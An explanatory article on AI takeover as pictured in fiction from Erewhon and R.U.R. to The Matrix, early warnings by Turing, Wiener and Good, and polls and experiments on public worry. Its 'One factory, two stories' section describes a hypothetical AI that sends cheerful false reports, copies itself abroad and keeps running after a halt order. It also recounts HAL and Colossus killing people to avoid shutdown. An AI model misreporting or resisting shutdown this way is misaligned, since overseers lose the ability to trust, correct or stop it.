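# AI Takeover in the Public Imagination and the Debate over Long-Term Control

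## What is an AI takeover, and where does the popular picture of it come from?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence systems, not people, hold decisive power over what happens in the world. The definition covers both a seizure of power within days and a gradual handover lasting decades, in which people let software run more and more of the economy until nobody could take back control. It applies whether the takeover kills everyone or leaves everyone alive and comfortable but with no say in anything important.

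An artificial agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions, such as a program that books a trip and rebooks it when the airline cancels. Long-term control means people's lasting ability to direct, correct and shut down artificial agents as those agents grow more capable. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop an important AI system. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want, and it can be trivial or grave depending on what the system can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. Much of the writing on AI takeover assumes superintelligence, though a takeover would not strictly require it.

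The definition covers much more than the takeover familiar from films, in which a machine becomes conscious, turns hostile and wages open war on humanity.

### From *Erewhon* to *The Matrix*

Stories about intelligent machines are far older than computers, and the oldest are not frightening. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a review produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, begins with Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden attendants faithfully serve the smith god Hephaestus. The review uses Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as its model for the story of rebellion, although Frankenstein's creature is biological. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein refuses to make his creature a mate because he fears their descendants would endanger humankind.

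Samuel Butler moved the threat to machinery. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a remote country whose people have given up machines, and three of its chapters set out the treatise that persuaded them to. Its Darwinian reasoning is that conscious beings have existed for perhaps twenty million years and machines have advanced enormously in the last thousand, so no one can say what machines will become in another twenty million. The Erewhonians decide to stop the process while they still can. Butler's machines improve and people come to depend on them, but the machines have no desires and never rebel.

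The full uprising story begins with Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the Czech play of 1920 that introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, forced labour. Its robots are manufactured workers of flesh and skin. In the English stage version, a scientist, Doctor Gall, secretly makes them more like human beings because Helena, the factory director's wife, wants him to. They become aware of their superiority and start to hate people. A robot named Radius announces that he wants to be "master over people", and a robot organisation orders the killing of all mankind but spares the factories, since work must go on. The robots win and leave only one man alive, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. When he asks why they destroyed the others, Radius tells him to read history and says that "slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings".

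Much of the play concerns orders, dividends and armaments, which may surprise someone who knows only the later films. People have lost control well before the robots revolt. Workers smash the robots, so other people give the robots guns, and governments then buy them as soldiers. Human births stop, and the universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and the armies want more robots. Gall explains that nobody dares to propose closing the factory, because "it's more convenient to get your work done by the Robots". The directors believe the manuscript that explains how to make robots gives them leverage, because the robots will die out without it, but Helena burned it that morning.

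Isaac Asimov grew tired of stories in which a creation rises against its maker, a fear he called the "Frankenstein complex". In his robot stories of the 1940s, he gave the machines Three Laws: a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm; it must obey orders, unless that would cause harm; and it must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the other two laws. Many of the stories are about situations the laws don't settle. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that plan the world economy quietly ease their human opponents out of positions of influence because they calculate that humanity would come to harm without the computers. This is a full AI takeover, carried out without violence or hostility.

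HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), takes over only its own spacecraft. It kills most of the crew after learning that they are prepared to disconnect it, which it believes would endanger the mission. The surviving astronaut then disconnects it. The makers of Colossus, the defence computer in D. F. Jones's 1966 novel and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), give it command of nuclear weapons and the goal of preventing war. In the film, it links up with its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two end war by ruling the world themselves. When the makers covertly try to regain control, Colossus kills enough people to make them stop, and it offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death.

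*The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) supplied the most lasting popular images of an AI takeover. In *The Terminator*, an American military network called Skynet becomes self-aware, judges all people to be a threat and starts a nuclear war. It then hunts the survivors with machines, some of which can pass for human. The survivors are winning, so Skynet sends an assassin back in time. The 1991 sequel complicates Skynet's motive by having it launch its missiles after its alarmed operators try to switch it off. The first film is now regularly cited in arguments about autonomous weapons. In *The Matrix*, the machines have already won their war. They keep people in pods as a source of electricity and occupy their minds with a simulated world, while a band of escaped humans fights on. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers on the prospect of superintelligence,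 notes that people would be a poor source of electricity, since a human body yields about as much as a potato and costs a lot more to farm.

### What the stories share

In the popular picture of an AI takeover, a machine becomes conscious, acts from malice or revenge, has a humanlike body, and starts a war that people can win. Of the works above, only *The Terminator* has all four elements, and its machine's malice may be closer to fear. *R.U.R.* has the consciousness, the hatred and the human form, but the humans lose. HAL and Colossus talk like people, but neither has a humanlike body or shows clear hatred of humanity. Butler's machines and Asimov's economic planners have almost none of the four elements. The film version of a takeover draws on only part of this tradition and emerged fairly late in it.

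Fictional AIs still have human bodies partly for practical reasons. The Royal Society review gives three explanations: people take themselves as the pattern for any intelligent being, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and film and television need actors. Aggressive machines seem more specific to Western fiction. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's announcement of the review, contrasted Western figures like the Terminator with Japanese fiction, where the machine is more often a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon.

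What does run through most of these works is control. At one of the workshops behind the Royal Society review, a researcher presented an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, recurred as a motif in films about AI. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, reached a similar result from 300 works, some of them non-fiction. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

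| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People no longer needing each other |
| Power over others | The machines turning against us |

In their account, control determines whether each hope turns into its matching fear. The last row bears directly on takeover stories. People want strong, obedient machines because these give them an advantage over other people, and they fear an uprising if the machines stop obeying but stay strong. Čapek's governments, which buy robots by the shipload for their armies, fit this pattern. Someone else might not have chosen these four headings, but the subtitle analysis used another method and also identified control as important.

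### Scientists gave the warning early

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, raised the possibility of a takeover when only a handful of computers existed. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) argued that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). Machines would not die, he said, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, and he referred listeners to *Erewhon* for an account of this. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, discusses another of Turing's warnings from that year alongside HAL 9000. In it, Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the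 power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

Turing said little about how people would lose control of machines. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a fuller account. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by disputing the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course. Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). It adjusted its strategy based on past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it.

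Wiener next argued that people may not be able to stop a machine in time if it works faster than they can follow. They need to know when to use the off switch, and the machine may do its damage before they do. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. If people cannot count on intervening, the outcome depends on the instructions they gave at the start. Wiener wrote that they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

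Wiener used tales to illustrate what happens otherwise. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener also gave examples of his own. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with bottles he could not sell before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points by sacrificing the nation's survival. He also described a paradox in slavery, which is that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

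I. J. Good, the third of these early figures, was more hopeful. He was a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 he published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" while working in Oxford, as History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* records. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He had sketched the same idea in 1959, according to Muehlhauser.

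People often quote Good's conclusion that this machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make. Gizmodo points out that they tend to leave out both his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" and the paper's first sentence, in which Good stated that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Fiction and research borrowed from each other throughout. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler. Good thought it curious that so few people outside science fiction made his point about control, and he added, in a passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He later advised Kubrick on supercomputers for *2001*, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*. Frank Herbert's *Dune* is set after a crusade against thinking machines called the Butlerian Jihad,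 a name Sci Phi Journal traces to Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*.

### One factory, two stories

The takeover that worried researchers describe today descends from Wiener more than from Čapek. His bottle factory, with a little invention, shows the difference.

In the film, the computer that runs the factory wakes up one night. It has watched its owners for years and despises them. It locks the gates, sends the forklifts after the night shift and declares that the age of man is over. A maintenance engineer crawls through a duct to the main breaker and pulls it.

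In the researchers' version, the owners of a bottle factory tell an AI system to make as many bottles as possible, and they give it the accounts and the authority to sign contracts. It uses these to buy sand and electricity. It learns from its data that every stoppage reduces output and that stoppages tend to follow bad news, so it makes its reports cheerful. It also runs copies of itself on rented computers in another country, so that production will continue if somebody shuts down the machine on the site. When the owners finally order a halt, the factory keeps running. The system never becomes conscious or resents the owners; it treats them only as a cause of stoppages. If it ran a national power grid or a large share of the world economy instead of a bottle factory, the loss of control would start to look like a takeover.

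None of those steps requires consciousness, hatred or a body. Each one helps to make bottles, and most would help with almost any other goal too, which researchers call instrumental convergence. The harm is a side effect of pursuing the goal competently, and the physicist Stephen Hawking compared it to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project flooding an anthill without having anything against ants. Eden, who had edited a volume of essays for and against superintelligence, reported that nearly all the scientifically informed accounts rejected the robot uprising and attributed the danger to indifference. Which accounts counted as informed was partly his own judgment, but his description matches what Wiener had written half a century earlier.

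The two versions also differ in when people find out that something is wrong. In the film, there is a moment when everyone knows the machine is an enemy, and the fight starts then. The factory owners get only good reports until the day their order fails. *Colossus* shows that a novelist could tell the second kind of story, since its computer pursues the goal its makers chose. Many AI researchers doubt that a real system would ever behave like the one in the bottle factory.

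## How worried is the public about an AI takeover?

When pollsters raise the possibility that AI could escape human control or end humanity, most Americans say they are worried. Few bring it up themselves, and very few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. Most polls about extinction or loss of control are American, so most of the figures here are too.

The newest polls were taken in September 2026, when the public had just heard warnings from inside the AI industry. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to slow down together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that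 AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted development slowed rather than stopped.

Two other September polls asked about human survival. Quinnipiac University published one as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The news outlet Politico ran the other, which Landymore (2026) described in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The magazine The Argument ran a poll in early summer, which Jain (2026) discussed in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked about extinction in two different ways, first in a June survey (YouGov, 2025) and then in *Artificial Intelligence* (YouGov, 2025). It ran a third poll for Yahoo News that October. Pew Research Center (2025) instead let people explain in their own words why they thought AI was risky.

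| Question, in brief | Answer | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 |
| What chance is there that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two thirds chose "moderate" or higher | Politico, over 2,000 US adults, September 2026 (Landymore) |
| How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 US adults, October 2025 (SmarterArticles) |
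| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 43% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov, 1,112 US adult citizens, June 2025 |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | The Argument, 3,008 US registered voters, May–June 2026 (Jain) |
| Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction? | 16% chose robots or AI | YouGov, 1,128 US adult citizens, August 2025 |
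| Why do you rate AI's risks to society as high? (own words) | About 10% of all adults mentioned control of AI | Pew Research Center, 5,023 US adults, June 2025 |

### How the question moves the answer

Some of that spread comes from timing, since the two highest figures date from September 2026. The two YouGov polls from the summer of 2025 better show the effect of wording, because the firm drew both samples from the same panel less than seven weeks apart. In June it asked how concerned people were about AI causing the end of the human race, and 43% were concerned, including 16% who were very concerned. In August it listed eleven possible causes of human extinction and let people choose up to three. Robots or AI were chosen by 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid.

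The gap between 43% in June and 16% in August could exist even if nobody changed their mind. The June question was only about AI, while the August question had people weigh AI against other threats. Someone who fears AI a good deal, but fears war, climate change and pandemics more, would be counted in the 43% but not the 16%. YouGov found the same pattern in 2023, when nearly half of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

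Polls that ask how concerned people are about an AI takeover don't show how likely they think it is. An airline passenger can be concerned about a crash she knows is extremely unlikely, simply because it would be so bad, and she might give a poll the same answer as a passenger who expects the plane to crash. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked about likelihood and risk separately. Each person rated 15 short scenarios from a set of 71 that included AI considering humans a threat. Across the scenarios, the 119 academic AI experts thought the developments were more likely than the 1,110 members of the public did but saw less risk in them, so people can evidently think something is more likely and worry about it less.

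Questions about concern don't always produce higher numbers than questions about likelihood. In June 2025, 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race, while in October 53% called it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Argument also asked about likelihood but got 27%, about half as many. Its sample was registered voters rather than all adults, and "destroy humanity" may suggest something looser than extinction, such as the ruin of civilisation. Politico's "moderate" chance is vaguer still, since one person may mean 5% by it and another 40%. The 17% who told Politico they were "almost certain" AI could wipe out humanity are easier to interpret, although they were agreeing only that it *could*.

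Many people also haven't settled on a view. In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. According to Android Central (2025), 61% thought it likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". At least 24% must have called both statements likely. The two are not strictly contradictory, because a system could get out of control without being smarter than people. But it seems more likely that many respondents considered each statement separately and found it plausible enough.

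In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57% of adults rated the risks of AI to society as high. Pew then asked this group for their main reason in an open-ended question, which didn't prompt them to think of a takeover. 27% named the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% damage to accurate information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other misuse. The 17% is about one in ten of all adults, and not all of them had a takeover in mind. The one answer Pew printed from people who gave that reason came from a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI. However, Pew asked only for the main reason, so a person could fear a takeover and still write about deepfakes. Pew also asked more than a year before the warnings of September 2026.

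Jain's poll shows that expecting extinction from AI had little influence on voters' political priorities, at least before that September. Although 27% of voters thought it was likely, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

### Jobs, false information and surveillance

When a poll measures both on the same scale, fewer people worry about extinction than about more familiar problems. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (fabricated but realistic video and audio), 50% about growing dependence on technology, and 16% about the end of the human race. In March 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general rather than AI, and 84% were very or somewhat concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, and 76% about government surveillance.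 In the same survey, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

Job loss is the most widely expected harm. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, in which 71% expected fewer jobs over twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Fewer people worry about their own jobs, however. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of people in work were very or fairly worried about their own.

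When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. In the same survey, 73% were concerned about human survival, so many of them may have been thinking of human misuse rather than a takeover.

People give control much more weight when asked what the government should do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October 2026. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People can easily call a goal important when they don't have to give anything up for it. Someone can also want AI kept under human control without expecting a catastrophe,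 which may be why the figure is so much higher than most of those for extinction.

### Changes since 2019, and other countries

*"Scary Robots"* (2019), a survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, is the baseline for British attitudes to AI. It covered four hopeful and four fearful stories about AI, matching the hopes and fears Cave and Dihal had found in fiction. According to Brauner and colleagues, the stories often made people anxious, and the benefits outweighed the risks in only two of the eight, one of which was AI making life easier, so at least two of the four hopeful stories must have failed to reassure people. The British public was therefore uneasy about AI three years before ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022.

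The public is still uneasy about AI. When King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in April 2026, 41% said they were afraid of AI, 48% said they would rather avoid it, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. The questions differ too much from those asked in 2019 to show whether fear has grown.

The trend is clearer in the United States, where pollsters have repeated their questions. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, with nearly all of the rise coming in the year after ChatGPT appeared. It was 52% again in June 2026. But among adults under 30, the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

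Fear of extinction has followed a different path, with YouGov's figure at 46% in 2023, 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The newest results, in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, show that a political divide has opened. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the liberal figure had risen to 61% and the conservative figure was 44%. Politico's poll found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate chance. Both groups have the same films to watch, so something other than films probably increased liberals' concern after 2023.

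Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, reports that people in China and India are often more optimistic than Americans and Britons. A 2021 study by Kelley and colleagues, cited by Brauner and colleagues, covered more than 10,000 people in eight countries and found more worry in the richer countries and more enthusiasm in the poorer ones. These comparisons measure attitudes to AI in general, so they would not identify someone in Lagos who is enthusiastic about AI at work but still thinks it could one day escape human control.

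### The imagination gap

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked people to describe a bad future themselves, whereas polls record whether people accept one that somebody else has described. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in IT. Half of the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. Each student imagined a very bad and a very good long-term future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, students said what they expected to happen.

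Students easily described bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third of them used a film as shorthand and assumed that the interviewer would know it, as when one answered "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

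The good futures were mostly short and vague. Students hoped for better healthcare or for robots that would wash the dishes, and many of their utopias differed little from the present except for having more appliances. Only a few could name a film with anything hopeful in it. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of positive stories.

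Most of the students, however, thought the films exaggerated a real problem and that anything so extreme was 100 to 200 years away. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six dismissed it entirely. The later group relied less on films because many of them had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about false information and lost jobs.

Sixty students in one city don't represent the public, as Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge, but the students' answers fit the American polls rather well. Someone who already imagines an AI takeover, but places it a century or more away, could easily tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity and then list the cost of living as her top issue. The interviews can't establish whether films make people more afraid, because that requires experiments.

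A shortage of hopeful stories may not fully explain the gap either, since AI companies have described plenty of good futures. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported in November that the polling firm Blue Rose Research had asked just over 2,000 Americans about such futures and found that many did not want them.

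## Does science fiction cause the worry?

Science fiction probably accounts for only a small part of the worry about AI, at least in the short run. Experiments that remind people of frightening films, or show them a picture of the Terminator, have barely changed average opinion. Surveys find weak and sometimes contradictory links between what people watch and what they think of AI, though the most devoted science-fiction viewers may be an exception. None of these studies could test how decades of takeover stories have affected a whole society.

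### How a film could change a belief

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to media portrayals shifts what people believe about the real world. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s, arguing that people who watched a lot of television, which showed a lot of crime, came to see the world as more violent than it was. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that someone who has watched hostile machines on screen for thirty years will expect real ones to be hostile, even if no single film changed her mind. It also predicts that people who watch more of these portrayals will be more worried.

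That prediction assumes that the machines on screen are mostly hostile, but many aren't. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 about which images they associated with AI in entertainment. More people chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527). A lifelong *Star Trek* viewer has spent many evenings watching Data, a loyal android officer, and cultivation might leave her fonder of machines.

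A second possible mechanism is absorption in a story, which psychologists call transportation. An absorbed viewer is less inclined to argue with what she sees, so a single film could change her mind. But *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which people used information from a story to answer questions about the real world, and did so less when the story was fantastic than when it was mundane, perhaps because they kept fantasy separate from what they knew. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus-group study about AI in health care, includes a participant who had probably first come across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and saw it as part of "a fantasy world". For a viewer like that, *The Terminator* could make a takeover seem less likely.

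Vivid examples may also matter because people tend to judge how likely something is by how quickly they can think of a case, which is one reason plane crashes seem more common than they are. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so the cases people can think of come mostly from fiction. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that the stories in popular books on superintelligence make the subject "a very easy thing to talk about", but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

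If films work through memory in this way, reminding people of them should change their answers. Researchers test this with priming, or bringing an idea to mind just before asking a question. Priming may be so common in the experiments because it takes one extra survey question, whereas a test of cultivation could take decades.

### The "killer robots" experiments

The best-known experiments concern autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners for a treaty against them call them "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten the public. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that accusation in 2013 and published the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. In a YouGov survey, she asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about handing targeting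 decisions to machines. The question described the machines in dry military language as weapons for half of them, and as "lethal robots" for the other half. A second question asked about a campaign to ban either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and the choice of words made almost no difference.

Carpenter and a colleague, Kevin Young, then ran a fuller experiment, which they published in 2018 and summarised on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and franchises they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this after the questions about autonomous weapons. The other half answered it first, so they had just been thinking about science fiction when they gave their opinion of the weapons. The experiment also tested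 the label "killer robots" again.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter found this only among the most avid viewers.

The link between heavy viewing and opposition is a correlation, because the researchers did not control how much science fiction people watched. They did control the order of the questions, so the extra opposition after the film questions is better evidence of a cause. Thinking about films seems to have hardened the avid viewers' opinions. But these viewers were a small part of a sample of 1,000, and an effect that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one that appears in everybody. Researchers should repeat the experiment with many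 more fans.

The lack of an effect on everyone else is also less conclusive than it looks. With 500 people in each group, an experiment like this will usually detect a shift of about nine percentage points, but it will often miss one of three or four. Some people may also picture the Terminator as soon as they read the words "autonomous weapons", so reminding them with a list of film titles would add little. Most importantly, both groups had grown up with the same films. If those films had raised everyone's opposition over the years, both groups would have started from the same higher level, and comparing them would not have shown the effect.

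Pictures had no more effect than film titles. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI in March 2020. Some, chosen at random, also saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. Others saw the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking household robots, or no picture. Average support for AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

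The pictures mattered slightly when combined with words. Some participants read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it "could spell the end of humanity". Average support, on a scale from 0 to 4, ranged from 2.22 among people who got the warning with the film villains to 2.70 among those who got the hopeful sentence with Alexa and Siri. A picture of the Terminator may therefore reinforce a frightening claim printed next to it, even if the picture has no effect alone. News articles about autonomous weapons have used such pictures, so the combination is realistic, but Bingaman and colleagues classed the effect as small.

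### Do people who watch more science fiction worry more?

Surveys can test for cultivation better than a reminder can, because they ask about long-term habits. Nader and colleagues asked people where they got their information about AI and what they thought AI could do. Of the 1,222 respondents, 228 (19%) ticked "take over the world", while 624 ticked "replace human jobs". People who got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace workers or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got information from the news. If films spread fear by spreading their plots, we would expect entertainment to be linked to belief in a takeover rather than to belief in job loss or surveillance.

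Whether people find the films believable may matter more. Among those who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically, 24% believed it could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who disagreed. Nader and colleagues report a significant relationship, but with 455 people in the first group and only 175 in the second, a five-point gap could easily be chance. Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret, because someone who already believes that AI could take over the world has a good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

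Questioning the same people twice is a stronger design because it shows whether viewing habits predict a later change of opinion. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this with the sample that had seen the pictures of Skynet and Siri. They questioned all 1,936 people in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later, asking each time whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. They also accounted for age, education, politics and several other differences between viewers and non-viewers.

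Science-fiction viewing predicted neither how much people supported AI in March nor how their support changed by the autumn. Following technology news did predict a change towards more support. In the first survey, Brewer and colleagues also asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction and 13% mentioned some danger, but only 1% mentioned both. Only 56 people, or 3%, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Regular viewers of science fiction were more likely to name a film or a character, but no more likely to name a danger. People who named a film or a character were no less supportive of AI than the rest.

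The link between science fiction and support depended on how closely people followed technology news and how often they talked about technology. Among people who followed the news closely, estimated support on the 0-to-4 scale was 2.89 for regular science-fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who rarely watched it. But among regular viewers, it was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues and 2.65 for those who seldom did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable, made the friendly machines in fiction seem more plausible, while conversation focused on the menacing ones. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't record what people talked about. Together with a third interaction that did not directly involve science fiction, these patterns explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's later views.

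These results are evidence against the idea that films are a major source of opposition to AI, but weaker evidence against cultivation, which is supposed to work slowly. A person who had watched science fiction for twenty years might have absorbed its message long before March 2020 and then not changed by October. The March results are more direct evidence against cultivation, because two decades of viewing should have left heavy viewers less supportive by then, and they weren't. However, general support for AI is a poor measure of fear of a takeover, since someone who fears losing control of AI can want more research on it for that reason.

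### Asking people what influenced them

Many people believe that fiction has influenced them. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 510 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023, and asked whether portrayals of AI weapons in popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons.

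| Country | Main answer about the influence of popular culture | "I don't know" when asked to explain |
|---|---|---|
| India | 57% said it had influenced them | 50% |
| United States | 51% said it had influenced them | 42% |
| France | 39% said it had influenced them | 58% |
| Japan | 51% were unsure | 76% |

As the last column shows, people found it much harder to say what the influence had been. Most of those who gave a proper explanation supported regulation, but few connected this with anything they had watched. One French respondent who did said that the Swedish television series *Real Humans* had made them see the need for laws to control abuses by both AI and people.

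Bode and colleagues rightly draw no causal conclusion from these answers, since people are often poor judges of what shaped their opinions, and a film can influence someone without frightening her. Indians were the most likely to report an influence, yet they were also the most positive about AI, and some welcomed it as a way to protect soldiers. In all four countries, the story people most often cited as an influence was the one in which AI provides smarter weapons. The machine uprising came second in three countries and had little influence in Japan.

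### Fiction that makes robots more welcome

Appel and colleagues ran a rarer kind of experiment, in which they showed 56 students a whole film. They randomly assigned each student to *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students found the two 2012 films equally absorbing. Afterwards they said how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly, how well such robots fitted their principles, and whether they would use one.

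Students who had watched *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of care robots, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. They were not significantly more willing to use one at either point. Appel and colleagues instead emphasise an indirect link between the film and willingness. Students with a clearer idea of the robots were more likely to feel that the robots fitted their principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use them. Random assignment supports only the first step, from the film to a clearer idea. The later steps are correlations, and students who already liked robots could have produced them.

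The overall result is also weak evidence that the film had no effect on willingness, because with fewer than 30 people per film, the experiment could reliably detect only a large change. The experiment does show that one film can leave a lasting impression of what a machine is for without much change in whether people want it. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may attract some people and put others off. If takeover films work the same way, they could give almost everyone a clear picture of Skynet while leaving opinion about AI divided.

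Other results point more firmly towards acceptance. In an earlier experiment that Appel and colleagues describe, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read an information leaflet about it. In Nader and colleagues' survey, leaving out those with no clear view either way, 83% of people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically were optimistic about its future, compared with 64% of people who found the portrayals unrealistic. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also less likely to think that AI could take people's jobs. People who watch more science fiction also tend to be more favourable to some other new technologies, such as gene editing.

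### Which comes first, the film or the worry?

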